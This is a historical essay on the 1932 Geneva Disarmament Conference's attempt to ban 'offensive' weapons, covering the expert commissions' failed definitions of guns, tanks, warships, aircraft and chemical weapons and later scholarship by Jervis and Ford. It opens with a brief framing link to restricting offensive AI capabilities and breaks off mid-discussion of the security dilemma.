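# Qualitative disarmament at the 1932 Geneva Conference and the problem of defining offensive AI capabilities

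## The proposal to ban offensive weapons

Qualitative disarmament means banning certain types of weapon, or placing them under international control, however many a state holds. It was one of the main ideas before the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932. On 22 April the conference accepted the idea in principle and asked military experts to identify the weapons that most favour attack. The experts disagreed about most of them, and the conference ended without a treaty. Scholars of war have argued since then about whether anyone can distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The question returned in 2025 and 2026, as governments and companies tried to identify and restrict AI capabilities that help attackers, chiefly in cybersecurity.

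Some 55 states took part in the conference, including the United States and the Soviet Union, although neither belonged to the League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War. The League's *Conference Documents* (1932) reproduce a draft treaty on which a Preparatory Commission had spent five years. The draft's tables for capping each country's troops contain no figures. For land weapons, the draft capped only the money a state could spend on them each year. The Commission had split nine to nine, with seven abstentions, on whether to limit the weapons directly.

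### Versailles, equality and security

In a speech to the British Parliament on 13 May 1932, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1932), Foreign Secretary John Simon traced the conference back to the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty of 1919 had forbidden Germany tanks, heavy artillery, large warships, aircraft carriers, submarines and all military and naval aircraft. (An opposition motion in Hansard's *Disarmament* later proposed to abolish the same weapons everywhere.) According to the preamble, Germany accepted these terms to "render possible the initiation of a general limitation" of armaments, and in a letter of the time the Allies called them "the first step" towards a reduction by everyone. Apart from naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, little had followed.

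By 1932 Germany wanted equality, which Simon described as a claim about status more than quantities. In his account, Germany would accept limits set by a convention that bound all states alike, but no longer those set by a treaty the victors had imposed. In April the German Chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, offered to continue to do without the forbidden weapons if every other country gave them up too, though he also wanted shorter military service and twice as many troops.

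France wanted security before disarmament. The French plan of February 1932 would have handed the largest bombers to the League, kept a middle class of aircraft at the League's disposal, and bound the signatories to help the victim of an attack. According to The Spectator's *M. Tardieu Stiffens* (1932), the French prime minister, André Tardieu, told a parliamentary committee in March that he would accept no increase in German arms and no French reductions without that plan. Simon doubted that an international force could work, because its general staff would have to plan in advance how to bomb a member state's capital with officers from that state present.

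### Numbers or types

Quantitative disarmament reduces the numbers of troops, weapons or tonnage, or the money spent on them. Simon thought it necessary but foresaw that each government would name its own ceiling with the next ten years in mind. A country that had been economising would ask for more than it had, to be safe, while a country already arming at full stretch could ask for a little more and look modest. Other states cannot outvote a government on what is enough for its own defence. Simon had heard pessimists say that the meeting might end as an "Armament Conference".

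A ban on a type of weapon avoids this bargaining, because the same rule applies to everyone. Simon wanted such bans alongside numerical limits, as a "cross-check". His examples were poison gas and the submarine, and he also counted a cap on a submarine's size or range as qualitative disarmament.

The method also offered a possible compromise between Germany and France. If all states gave up the weapons Germany had already lost, Germany would have equality without rearming. The Spectator (1932), a London weekly, remarked just before the conference opened that this programme had "not so much been proposed as proposed itself".

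### Why a ban was supposed to stop aggression

The military argument went back only to about 1930. Its chief advocates were Lord Robert Cecil, a leader of the British peace movement, and Basil Liddell Hart, a former army captain who wrote on military affairs. In his Daily Telegraph article *World Peace*, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted on 3 May 1932, Liddell Hart defined the task as making armies unable to invade a neighbour with any prospect of success.

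Liddell Hart began with fortresses. After beating France in 1870, the German army planned to attack through Lorraine again, but in 1879 its chief, the elder Moltke, dropped the plan because a new line of French forts made the attack almost hopeless. In 1897 his successor Schlieffen decided to go round the forts, through Belgium, where the defences were weaker. In 1914 German heavy artillery destroyed the Belgian fortresses of Liège and Namur and opened the way. Then machine guns stopped the armies, and they dug trenches. Field guns did little against men in trenches. For the rest of the war, he wrote, attackers made headway only with masses of heavy artillery and, later, tanks.

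Liddell Hart proposed abolishing the heavy gun and, as a second step, the heavy tank. Armies in 1932 had more machine guns and fewer heavy guns than in 1918, and too few tanks to make up the difference, so the defender already had the advantage. But while armies kept heavy guns and tanks as "tin-openers", a general could still persuade an ignorant statesman that an attack might work. Limiting all artillery to a calibre of four inches would make fortified frontiers close to impenetrable. Germany had already given up both weapons, and France would gain because its new frontier forts would become stronger without further building.

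He proposed to ban only the heavier tanks. He thought it impossible to tell a light tank from an armoured car or from the small tracked carriers that moved machine guns, and these light vehicles could not break a fortified line anyway. So even the most confident advocate of the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons divided a single type of weapon by size.

Cecil's concern was more political. TIME's *Arms for Disarmament* quoted his complaint that the French plan "starts at the wrong end". France demanded security before disarmament, but he and Liddell Hart reasoned that the right kind of ban would itself provide that security. Most supporters of the idea feared a lightning attack and wanted to ban the tanks and bombers it would need, so that each state could defend itself without outnumbering its neighbour.

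The argument relies on the example of the Western Front, where both sides had had time to dig in. Liddell Hart's own history weakens it, since Schlieffen planned to get past a strong frontier by marching round it. A ban on heavy guns does less to protect a state that has an open flank, or that is surprised before its machine guns are in place, than one whose defences cover the whole line of approach.

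### From the American proposal to the British resolution

The idea had wide support in the opening speeches. Hugh Gibson offered nine points for the United States on 9 February (*Address Delivered by the Honorable Hugh S. Gibson*, 1932). He argued that nearly all nations had promised not to wage aggressive war, so the conference could reasonably abolish weapons useful mainly for such wars. His eighth point called for special restrictions on tanks and heavy mobile guns, as arms "of a peculiarly offensive character".

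Other delegations proposed longer lists, which differed from one another. In the speeches that the League of Nations printed, Belgium named bombers and some long-range guns, while Argentina wanted to bar states outside the naval treaties from building capital ships above 10,000 tons. The Spanish delegate, Luis de Zulueta, proposed abolishing tanks, long-range and highly mobile artillery, large ships, long-range naval guns and every military aeroplane. He granted that the distinction between aggressive and other arms was "relative and empirical", but thought it would be quite easy to apply.

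On 11 April Gibson returned with a formal motion to abolish tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas. He put it to the General Commission, the conference's main negotiating body, on which all delegations sat. The Spectator (1932) gave the limit for guns as 155 millimetres. Gibson argued that security would not return "until we restored to defence that superiority over aggression which the world formerly enjoyed", as quoted in *10,000-Ton Limit*, a cable report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

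Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, backed him with a much broader plan. It would have abolished chemical and bacteriological warfare at once, cut battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines by a percentage each year, and reduced heavy artillery in stages, starting with the largest guns. Tardieu attacked the American motion on 12 April. The same day Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed a rival quantitative scheme that would have halved the Russian army, as Evening Star's *Gibe at Germany* (1932) reported. By 14 April, according to Papers Past's *Nations Take Sides On Armament Issues* (1932), Britain, Italy, Brazil and Turkey supported the United States, and Japan had joined France and several smaller European states in opposition.

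The British then looked for a text that France could not easily refuse. According to Lester (1932), in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*, the South African delegate, Charles te Water, complained angrily at a meeting of Commonwealth delegates on 17 April about the slow progress. Simon responded with a draft that named no weapons and approved only the principle of selecting and prohibiting certain classes of weapon, "without prejudice" to other proposals. He wanted the Commonwealth countries to sponsor it jointly, but te Water and Lester, the Irish delegate, disliked appearing as a British bloc, and Simon put it forward for Britain alone. Only France directly opposed the draft in the debate of 21 April, according to the Department of State's *List of Papers*, which summarises the American delegation's telegrams.

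French officials suspected that the draft resolution would push aside their plan to give bombers to the League. Tardieu hurried to Geneva to object, and Simon amended the draft to allow the chosen weapons to be "internationalised" instead of prohibited, though he said this did not commit Britain to internationalising them. Tardieu declared himself satisfied, but Thomas Wilford of New Zealand complained that the change had robbed the resolution of much of its value, as Papers Past's *Disarmament Conference* reported. Britain and France had accepted the same wording but still disagreed about what to do with the weapons.

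### The resolutions of 22 April 1932

The General Commission adopted two resolutions that day. The first, in the text that Hansard (1932) printed in June, approved the principle of qualitative disarmament, defined as the selection of certain kinds of weapon that a general treaty would either forbid every state to possess or use, or place under international control. The second instructed the conference's special commissions for land, sea and air to examine the whole range of armaments and select the weapons that were most specifically offensive in character, "most efficacious against national defence", or "most threatening to civilians".

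Because the criteria are joined by "or", a weapon can meet one without meeting the others. On Liddell Hart's account, the heavy tank is offensive in character and effective against a defended line, but a tank in a frontier battle endangers few civilians. Poison gas dropped on a city endangers many civilians but may not help an army cross a border. A very large gun in a frontier fort looks defensive in character, but if it can reach the forts across the border, it is also effective against national defences. Whether a submarine counts as offensive depends on who owns it and whom it threatens. A small state may keep a few to hold off a bombarding fleet, but an island that imports its food will see submarines as a threat to its merchant ships.

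The resolution did not rank the tests or explain what to do when they conflicted. The word "most" also required a ranking of weapons without setting a cutoff, so an expert who wanted a short list and one who wanted a long list could both claim to be following the instructions.

### Objections before the experts met

Tardieu doubted that bans would bind the states that mattered. On 13 April Papers Past reported that he had asked the General Commission whether a nation that broke its promise not to go to war would keep its promise not to use certain weapons. He then looked at the German delegation, whose country had built a powerful "pocket battleship" within the limits of Versailles, and wondered whether somebody might one day invent a pocket gun. Simon gave a partial answer in his speech of 13 May, when he said he wanted to limit a state's power to prepare in secret and strike without notice.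 A ban on possession would limit that power even for a state with no scruples, because an army cannot open a war with tanks it has not built. But the ban would be only as effective as the means of detecting secret production, and it would not cover the pocket gun, which would be legal.

Salvador de Madariaga of Spain raised a different doubt in a fable he told in reply to a Soviet proposal for total disarmament, according to a later retelling in TIME's *The Bears Plan*. At a conference of animals, the lion looks at the eagle and proposes abolishing talons. The tiger proposes abolishing tusks, and the elephant claws and jaws. The bear then suggests abolishing everything except the universal embrace. Winston Churchill had told a similar story in 1928 (International Churchill Society, 1928), in which the rhinoceros wants to forbid teeth but keep horns, which he calls "mainly defensive weapons".

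The American telegrams fit the fable. In an instruction of 2 April, the Department of State told Gibson to confine his April speech to land weapons and to leave out bombers and submarines for the moment. According to Department of State summaries, the War Department would accept no limit on coastal guns, officials would give up bombers only if others gave up submarines, and Washington refused to class the battleship as aggressive. The Americans defended their position by arguing that the naval powers had already made their sacrifice at the Washington and London conferences and that the land powers now owed an equivalent one. Grandi's plan came closer to answering the fable's criticism, since it took weapons from all three services and so from every great power.

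Churchill made the fullest attack on the proposal in the Commons on 13 May, after the resolutions had passed and while the experts were at work. According to Hansard, he mainly argued that almost any weapon can serve in attack or defence, and that an aggressor and his victim may both use it. A heavy gun was thought acceptable in a fortress but objectionable in the field. After the Germans invaded France in 1914, they dug in and held thirteen provinces with the machine gun, which the reformers called defensive, and the Allies invented the tank, which the reformers called offensive, to drive them out.

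The tank is the hardest example for Liddell Hart's theory. Weapons that hold ground can hold seized ground just as well, so banning weapons that can break a line could reward whoever attacks first. Liddell Hart would have answered that an invader without heavy guns could not seize the ground in the first place. Churchill disagreed on the facts, claiming that the invasion of 1914 had reached its climax without heavy guns, tanks or gas. He was wrong about the guns, which the Germans used against the Belgian forts, but it is less clear that lacking them would have stopped the German army altogether.

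Simon, speaking before Churchill, had conceded that nobody could draw a "precise scientific distinction", but he maintained that some cases were plain, such as a fort standing well behind a frontier. He also asked why the Allies had taken those particular weapons from Germany if the distinction meant nothing. The Allies' choice does show that they thought the weapons useful for attack, but they had no reason in 1919 to ask whether Germany might also need them for defence. A later speaker in the debate rejected the example of the fort, arguing that invading armies had always used forts as bases for attack. The same speaker said of the British and French positions on submarines that "we are right and the French are right".

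Churchill also objected on political grounds. He did not want Germany and France to come anywhere near equality in military strength because he thought French superiority was keeping the peace, so the scheme's appeal to Germany counted against it. Liddell Hart expected fortification to keep France just as safe at less risk, but a French government that accepted his proposal would have had to give up its heavy guns before finding out whether he was right.

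Churchill predicted that the experts would produce nothing except "agreements to differ", and called the attempt "a silly expedient". He preferred to ban weapons that kill indiscriminately and far from the fighting, and above all to ban the bombing of open towns. Simon then read out part of a resolution he had moved at Geneva, which made the risk to civilians one of the tests, and asked for Churchill's support. Churchill gave it gladly, and urged him to develop that test and drop the attempt to define offensive weapons.

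## How the experts tried to define offensive weapons

The commissions for land, sea and air began work on 26 April 1932. On 10 May the General Commission referred the question of gas and germ weapons to a separate committee of fourteen states, and all four bodies had reported by 8 June. They had to apply the three criteria of 22 April and spent much of their time deciding what the criteria meant.

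### Guns and concrete

The Land Commission reasoned that a weapon effective against national defence was offensive, and so merged the first two criteria. It then asked a committee of experts what a gun needed to break a fortified line, which they could measure. A 155-millimetre shell weighing 43 kilograms penetrated 45 centimetres into concrete, and a 280-millimetre shell weighing 200 kilograms penetrated 65 centimetres. An army needed guns of more than 320 millimetres to destroy the main works of a very strong fort, with about two metres of concrete, and guns of about 250 millimetres against a medium fort, with about one metre. On 23 May the commission agreed unanimously that mobile guns in these two classes most threatened national defence.

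The delegations' agreement did not extend to guns below 250 millimetres. Guns of 150 to 220 millimetres could wreck most trenches and field works, and 150 was the most common calibre in use. One group of delegations put the limit at about 100 millimetres, another at 155 and a third at 220, while some thought mid-sized guns were more necessary to defence than dangerous to it. What a gun can destroy depends on what the other side has built, so a country without forts has reason to fear guns that pose little threat to a country protected by thick concrete.

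General van Tuinen, the Dutch expert, tried to get round this. He wrote that concrete takes four or five weeks to harden, so an invader could not build concrete shelters in time on the ground he had seized. Any concrete on the battlefield would belong to the defender, and only an aggressor would need guns that could break it. He therefore proposed a maximum calibre of 155 millimetres. His argument holds for a short war, but after 1914 the Germans stayed in France for four years, which gave them time to build concrete shelters there.

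The test of danger to civilians led to a dispute about how deep a battlefield was. Guns of more than 105 millimetres could reach 15 kilometres beyond the front line, and guns of more than 200 millimetres could reach 25. Six delegations, including those of Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, held that the troops in a battle occupied 15 to 20 kilometres on each side. Eighteen others, including those of Britain, France and the United States, replied that reserves with lorries might wait 50 kilometres back and still arrive within five or six hours. Most heavy guns could hit towns beyond a battlefield that ended 15 kilometres from the front line, but no gun in ordinary use could fire past one that extended 50 kilometres.

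The delegations also disagreed about forts. Simon had cited a fort well behind a frontier as a clear example of a defensive weapon, but Germany pointed out that a fort close to the frontier can shelter troops for an attack and fire on the neighbour's territory. Belgium answered that forts cannot invade anybody, and that a state planning aggression would spend its money on a field army. Spain considered forts defensive in themselves but granted that they let a state hold one stretch of frontier with few men and mass the rest of its troops elsewhere. The commission forwarded these papers without giving an opinion.

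### Tanks and tractors

The experts agreed that no armoured vehicle intended for field armies could storm even a medium fort. But tanks could cross trenches, and the delegations drew three different conclusions from that.

Many experts wanted to class every tank as offensive because tanks made a surprise attack much easier. Another large group, which included Britain, wanted to class only tanks above 20 to 25 tons as offensive. The British said that a tank had to weigh about 35 tons to cross a gap of 2.4 to 3 metres, while a 16-ton tank could cross 2.2 metres in good conditions and a tank under 10 tons no more than 1.5 metres. Other experts said that tanks of only 7 tons had already succeeded against strongly organised positions.

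France put the limit at 70 tons, the minimum weight it thought a tank would need to attack a permanent fort. Its delegates argued that tanks were becoming more useful to defenders. Troops in a prepared position can set up anti-tank guns in advance, but advancing troops have trouble bringing such guns with them, so they are exposed to a counter-attack with tanks. The French also described very heavy tanks as mobile fortresses that could hardly leave the area prepared for them. Gibson noticed that this conflicted with their case for banning only the heaviest tanks. He had understood the French to believe that medium tanks might be offensive and very heavy ones could only be defensive.

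The proposals differed on whether to allow a 22-ton tank. Germany, which on 14 June submitted a complete list of weapons to ban, would have abolished all tanks. Britain would have allowed a 22-ton tank in May, when its delegates proposed a limit of 25 tons, but banned it in July, when the government's limit was 20 tons, according to Hansard (1932). France would have allowed it throughout. In July the British government argued that lighter tanks were unsuitable for an assault because they had thin armour and limited ability to cross trenches. It added that a small volunteer army needed them to make up for its lack of men, a reason that would apply whether or not the tanks were offensive.

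The delegations also worried that tractors could be converted into tanks. The experts estimated that a country with the right industry could begin turning out improvised tanks in quantity within three weeks, and armoured cars within a week to ten days. Thicker ordinary steel would do if bullet-proof plate was unavailable. A converted tractor would usually lack a turret and fight less well than a real tank. Even so, some delegations thought it useless to ban light tanks that a factory could replace so easily. Others feared that a ban on any armoured vehicle would favour countries with a large metal industry, which could design farm and commercial vehicles with conversion in mind. Poland insisted that a ban on tanks come with measures against converting tractors and against using tractor factories to make tanks.

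Several delegations called the danger of converting tractors to military use highly exaggerated. They had a good case about the surprise attack that most of them feared, since the conversion would take three weeks and give a watchful neighbour some warning. In a longer war, the country with the tractor factories would still have the advantage.

### Warships and their owners

The Naval Commission found that nearly all naval weapons were both offensive and defensive, and that the balance varied with each country's circumstances. It therefore asked instead which weapons would be most likely to bring quick success to a state that adopted a policy of armed aggression, or to one that undertook offensive operations. Delegations could choose which situation to consider. They still failed to agree on a common text, and the commission submitted a collection of national statements.

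The table shows the views of six naval powers beside the ships they had in service. The ship figures are those the First Lord of the Admiralty gave Parliament, in Hansard's *British and Foreign War Vessels*. Capital ships are battleships and battlecruisers. The British figures cover the whole Commonwealth, and a few of the carriers are seaplane carriers or transports.

| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
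|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15; not offensive | 8; depends on the aircraft aboard | 54; not especially offensive, but a threat to civilians |
| United States | 15; not offensive | 3; not offensive | 82; offensive and a threat to civilians |
| Japan | 10; not offensive | 4; offensive | 60; not offensive |
| France | 9; offensive above an unstated size | 2; not offensive without bombers | 75; not offensive |
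| Italy | 4; offensive | 1; offensive | 42; offensive only if capital ships disappear |
| Germany | 4; offensive above 10,000 tons | None; offensive | None; offensive, according to Versailles |

The three countries with the most capital ships denied that such ships were offensive. The limit Germany proposed would have exempted the "pocket battleships" it was building. Time reported that the French delegate, Charles Dumont, called these ships "definitely offensive", and that Baron von Rheinbaben of Germany responded by asking him about the big ships that had blockaded German ports in the World War.

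What a navy relied on and what it feared explwain its answers better than what it owned. The United States had more submarines than any other country but wanted them abolished, and Japan condemned carriers although it had four. Japan argued that aircraft based on shore could defend a coast better and more cheaply than carriers could, so it would lose less from a ban than a navy that had to cross an ocean to reach it. Gibson told Washington on 28 May that his instructions allowed him to agree to abolish submarines but not carriers. The American statements in the naval report classified the two accordingly.

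The delegations' best arguments were about submarines. Britain, Australia and Argentina pointed out that a submarine has no room for the spare crew it would need to take a captured merchant ship into port, or for the sailors of a ship it sinks. It is also so weak on the surface that it may lose a fight with a merchant ship, so its captain must often let the ship go or break the rules of war. France and eight other countries replied that submarines had sunk merchant ships in the World War because governments ordered it, so the cause was political and not technical. Both accounts can be true, because a submarine's design makes the rules hard to obey and its government decides whether the captain must obey them anyway.

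Several smaller navies wanted to class only large submarines as offensive. Portugal suggested 1,200 tons as the most a coastal submarine needed, Spain set the limit at 1,000, and the Soviet Union was chiefly concerned about boats of more than 600. France, Italy, Finland and Venezuela rejected any such limit because a small submarine is just as effective in narrow waters. Japan wanted to be free to build submarines of up to 2,000 tons and maintained that size made no difference. Yet a later Japanese plan would have scrapped long-range submarines and kept short-range ones. Time's *International Japanese Plan* reported that the admiral who presented it claimed to stand for "a sharp distinction between offensive and defensive naval weapons".

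Weapons were hard to judge one at a time because some were defensive only as long as others existed. Italy and China held that fleets needed submarines for defence as long as other fleets had capital ships. Britain, the United States, Italy and Argentina agreed that mines in the open sea endangered civilians, but would recommend banning them only if submarines were banned too, since mines were a good defence against submarines. In his telegram of 28 May, Gibson concluded that the technical committees would never get anywhere by treating each item separately, and that the only hope was a general scheme in which every country gave up something it wanted in return for something else.

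### Aircraft, military and civil

Germany asked the Air Commission to class all military aviation as offensive and lost by 22 votes to 7. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the German delegate argued that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished his country's air force because of its aggressive nature. Germany also argued that a country with no fighters and no anti-aircraft guns is defenceless against any aeroplane, large or small. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, which the peace treaties had also disarmed, voted with Germany, as did China, Turkey and the Soviet Union.

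The majority wanted to separate the more dangerous aircraft from the less dangerous. They agreed that the danger from an aircraft depended on the load it could carry and its ability to reach a target, but they disagreed about which features to measure. Eighteen delegations thought it was enough to measure unladen weight, the weight without crew, fuel or military equipment. Twenty-one wanted to add horsepower and wing area, because two aeroplanes of the same unladen weight can carry very different loads if one has a stronger engine or different wings. The eighteen objected that nobody could define horsepower satisfactorily and that a state could easily alter both engines and wings.

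Seven delegations, including the Dutch, Swedish and Spanish ones, studied aeroplanes then in service and proposed two limits. Almost every machine above 1,500 to 1,600 kilograms unladen met all three criteria. No machine within 600 kilograms, 200 horsepower and 25 square metres of wing did. The delegations could find no simple rule for aircraft between these limits. France's February plan also proposed two limits, without figures, to mark off its middle class of aircraft.

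The commission's technical study shows why so many weapons were hard to classify. An aircraft needed a load of at least three tons, counting crew and fuel, to bomb an enemy air base effectively. But some long-range scouting aircraft needed to carry three to six and a half tons, and several important countries used the same machines for bombing and scouting, so the commission could not single out "bombers" by name. Seriously damaging a permanent fort took a load of five or six tons, but even a small aeroplane threatened a city if it could reach it with a few gas or incendiary bombs. A load limit low enough to protect cities would have eliminated nearly every military aircraft, including those a defender needed to find and delay an invader.

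Civil aviation made weight limits even less reassuring. The heaviest civil aircraft could lift about 27 tons and the heaviest military one about 15, so a ban on large military aircraft would have left the greatest carrying capacity with the airlines. The commission agreed only that civil aircraft could serve military ends "in varying degrees". Hungary objected that a country without an air force could not absorb airliners into one. The Soviet delegation refused to treat any civil aircraft as a weapon, and Persia would not judge military aviation until the conference had decided what to do about civil aviation.

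The German list of 14 June used five conditions instead of measurements. An aircraft counted as military if it met any one of them, such as having a military crew, having fittings for bombs or guns, or being requisitioned by an armed force. But an ordinary airliner would come under the ban only once a government took it over, and by then war might already have started.

### Gibson's explanation

In a telegram of 31 May, Gibson blamed politics for the failure to define armoured vehicles. He called the technical committee's reply "verbose, indeterminate and inconclusive", and relayed the views of Colonel Strong, who had represented the United States on the committee. Strong reported that the defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties had taken from them. According to him, France wanted no restriction on mechanised warfare, Britain feared for its lighter tanks and supply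 vehicles, and Poland feared losing a means of defence against the Soviet Union. In a reservation to the land report, the Soviet delegation similarly said that the experts were only expressing the wishes of their delegations.

Germany's list supports this explanation. The list covered guns above about 100 millimetres, all tanks, capital ships above 10,000 tons, aircraft carriers, submarines and all military aircraft, nearly all of which Germany had already lost. It also included any fortress with outworks less than 15 kilometres from a frontier. Gibson did not apply the explanation to his own delegation, though its views on carriers and submarines fit well.

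He was largely right about the difference between a tank and an armoured car, the question that had annoyed him most. By 7 June many delegations had accepted a workable description. A tank was fully armoured, usually ran on tracks, and could cross broken ground and overcome obstacles on a battlefield. An armoured car had wheels, kept mainly to roads and did reconnaissance. Light tanks were still hard to distinguish from armoured cars, but some delegations suggested settling the doubtful cases by convention, which a treaty can do if governments are willing.

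Goodwill would not have removed the other difficulties, because a scouting aircraft could still have carried bombs and a factory could still have put armour on a tractor. Despite their political differences, the experts had agreed on what a shell of a given size does to concrete. They disagreed about which country's defences the shell would hit, and each tended to imagine those of their own country. Where the technical facts allowed several answers, political interest determined which one they gave.

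The lack of definitions soon had practical consequences. On 7 July a member of Parliament asked how many tanks and heavy mobile guns Britain would have to scrap under the latest American proposals. Mr Cooper, the War Office minister, declined to anticipate how the Geneva conference might interpret either term (Hansard, 1932).

### How the chemical committee reached agreement

The committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons finished in seven meetings. *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (Rutgers, 1932) reported that its members agreed unanimously that gas threatened civilians, because the side that releases it can no longer control where it goes. Most also thought gas was specifically offensive, but others believed it might serve defence equally well. The committee saw no point in pursuing the matter, since meeting one criterion was enough. Churchill had urged Simon to take much the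 same course with weapons in general.

It then had to define a chemical weapon, although many of the substances had peaceful uses. It decided that a chemical becomes a weapon only through its use, and its definition covered the use of any substance harmful to people or animals "for the purpose of injuring an adversary". Defining the weapons by their physiological effect also covered substances not yet discovered, which a list of gases would have missed. Later treaties on chemical and biological weapons took a similar approach, now known as the general purpose criterion.

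The committee refused to rank gases by how harmful they were. It reasoned that troops under attack would have trouble identifying a gas and might in good faith accuse an enemy of using a forbidden one. One delegation objected that tear gas did not really threaten civilians and was useful to the police. The committee accepted police use but kept tear gas in the wartime ban. It exempted harmless smoke screens and the fumes from ordinary explosives, unless the explosives had been designed to produce more fumes.

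It relied even less on the three criteria when judging other weapons. It condemned germ warfare as revolting to the conscience of humanity, whatever the criteria implied, and flame-throwers because they caused needless suffering. It also condemned incendiary projectiles, except those designed and used only against aircraft.

The committee had an easier task than the others because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of gas in war, though several states had yet to ratify it. The committee dealt mainly with use. It condemned equipment made specially for gas warfare but left open how any ban would work. The Soviet delegation complained that preparations in peacetime mattered far more than rules for wartime. The American government had already decided against a ban on preparation. In an instruction of 14 May, summarised by the Department of State, it held that a promise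 not to prepare or manufacture gas would have little value because interfering with civilian industry was impracticable. Gibson worried that insisting on the right to prepare would look like bad faith. Chemical works posed the same problem as the tractor factory and the airliner, and an inspector could not have used a definition based on wartime use to decide which works to close.

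## Why the proposal failed and what scholars learned from it

### From the Hoover plan to Germany's withdrawal

On 22 June 1932, two weeks after the experts finished, Gibson read the General Commission a plan from President Herbert Hoover to cut the world's armaments by nearly one-third. In the text the League of Nations printed, Hoover proposed to abolish all tanks, large mobile guns and bombing aircraft, and to prohibit chemical warfare and all bombing from the air. He put no limit on fixed forts because he wanted to increase "the comparative power of defence".

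Hoover combined these bans with cuts in numbers. He divided each army into a "police component", which kept order at home, and a "defence component". The Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany 100,000 soldiers for about 65 million people, so he set the police component for all countries at the same ratio, one soldier for every 650 people, with corrections for colonies. He proposed to cut the defence component by a third. A country of 39 million people with 300,000 soldiers would have counted 60,000 as police, cut the other 240,000 to 160,000, and kept 220,000 in total. Germany, which had only a police component, would have cut nothing.

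At sea, where the United States was strongest, Hoover proposed percentage cuts of a third for battleships and submarines and a quarter for aircraft carriers, cruisers and destroyers. Gibson said that the United States would give up more than 300,000 tons of ships, about 900 tanks, 300 bombers and over a thousand heavy guns.

In its reply of 7 July, Britain welcomed Hoover's principles but proposed changing most of his measures. It preferred reducing the size of battleships to reducing their number, and proposed lowering the limit for new ones from 35,000 tons to 22,000. It still wanted to abolish submarines or, failing that, to limit them to 250 tons, whereas Hoover would have allowed 1,200. It also proposed prohibiting bombing "save within limits" that a convention would define, and capping the weight of military aircraft except troop carriers and flying boats. In the same statement, as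 Hansard records, the government said Britain relied on aircraft more than any other power did to "police and control undeveloped regions".

On 23 July the General Commission adopted a resolution that made it a "primary objective" to reduce the means of attack. It left almost every limit unspecified, including the maximum weight for tanks and the separate maximum calibres for coastal, fortress and mobile guns. The delegates agreed to abolish bombing if they could also agree to limit military aircraft and control civil ones. They prohibited air attacks on civilians outright, and banned chemical, bacteriological and incendiary warfare on the terms the chemical committee had recommended. Germany and the Soviet Union voted against the resolution. Germany then stayed away until December, when the other leading powers accepted its claim to equality in principle.

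In his October *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), Madariaga warned that the ban on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless states also abolished bombing or confined it to military targets. He recommended a new committee to set the limits on aircraft that the Air Commission had failed to set.

In March 1933 the British government proposed a complete draft treaty that would have abolished bombing except for police purposes in distant regions. The exception "produced a storm" when the General Commission discussed it in May, according to the Gisborne Times' *War from Air* (1933). Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain, argued that bombing unruly tribes saved lives because the alternative was to send troops, and that a warning was usually enough. He offered to name the regions. The American delegate replied that any exception would weaken the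 growing conviction that bombing was a crime. Others asked sarcastically why people in remote regions should enjoy a fruit of civilisation denied to those nearer the capital.

Adolf Hitler became German chancellor in January 1933. On 14 October his government left the conference and announced that it would leave the League, after Britain, France and the United States had backed a trial period of several years before Germany could have the types of weapon that other states kept. The conference continued into 1934 without producing a treaty.

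### Was the line impossible, or only unwelcome?

One explanation of the failure is that nobody can separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The remark became famous largely through *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which became the starting point for most later work on the subject. Jervis took nearly all his evidence about Geneva from Marion Boggs's 1941 study, *Attempts to Define and Limit "Aggressive" Armament in Diplomacy and Strategy*, which examined the arguments for and against the distinction. One passage he took from Boggs offers a more modest test than the delegates had used. Even if nobody can determine a weapon's absolute character, it may be possible to judge whether it is more useful in attack or in defence.

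The other explanation is that states with opposed interests would have blocked any line between offensive and defensive weapons, however clear. Ford (2021), a former American arms control official, takes broadly this view in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*. He attributes the collapse of the interwar treaties to rivalry among the great powers and to the ambitions of Germany, Japan and Italy. By the end, he argues, the only states still accepting limits were those that did not particularly fear one another. He also points to a 1927 naval conference where Britain and the United States failed to agree on the numbers and guns of their cruisers. Neither was planning to attack the other, and they did not have to decide which ships were offensive.

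The quarrel over bombing supports Ford. A rule against bombing governs what pilots do, so the delegates could have adopted it without deciding which aircraft were offensive, but Britain wanted an exception for the kind of bombing it did most often. Germany's departure also supports him, because even a perfect definition of a tank would not have settled whether Germany could own one. Civil aircraft did pose a real technical difficulty, however, since a government that gave up its bombers in good faith would still have had to worry about a neighbour's airliners.

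Some historians think that the 1932 conference could have banned tanks, and that the great powers' military experts prevented it to save a handful of experimental machines. They point out that Churchill and J. F. C. Fuller, a British theorist of tank warfare, had easily identified the weapons that would revive the offensive when they wanted armies to acquire them. Doubts about distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons arose when somebody proposed to abolish the offensive ones. Hitler later used tanks and bombers for the lightning attacks that the reformers had feared.

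Hoover's offer makes this account more plausible, because the United States and Germany had by then both proposed to abolish every tank. But Britain and France had instead proposed limits of 20 and 70 tons respectively. A ban would also have been hard to enforce. Versailles already forbade Germany to have tanks, and Germany built them anyway. If France had given up its own, it would have lost what the strategist Bernard Brodie considered the best means of stopping the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940. Jervis answers that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but this assumes that Germany would have obeyed the ban. A general ban might still have helped by removing the German grievance about unequal treatment and making the first German tank a clear warning. The other powers would have had to act on that warning, however, and they did little when Hitler openly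 announced rearmament in 1935.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Jervis wanted to explain why states content with what they have still arm against one another. They face a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, for example, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut any rival off from its colonies. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things.

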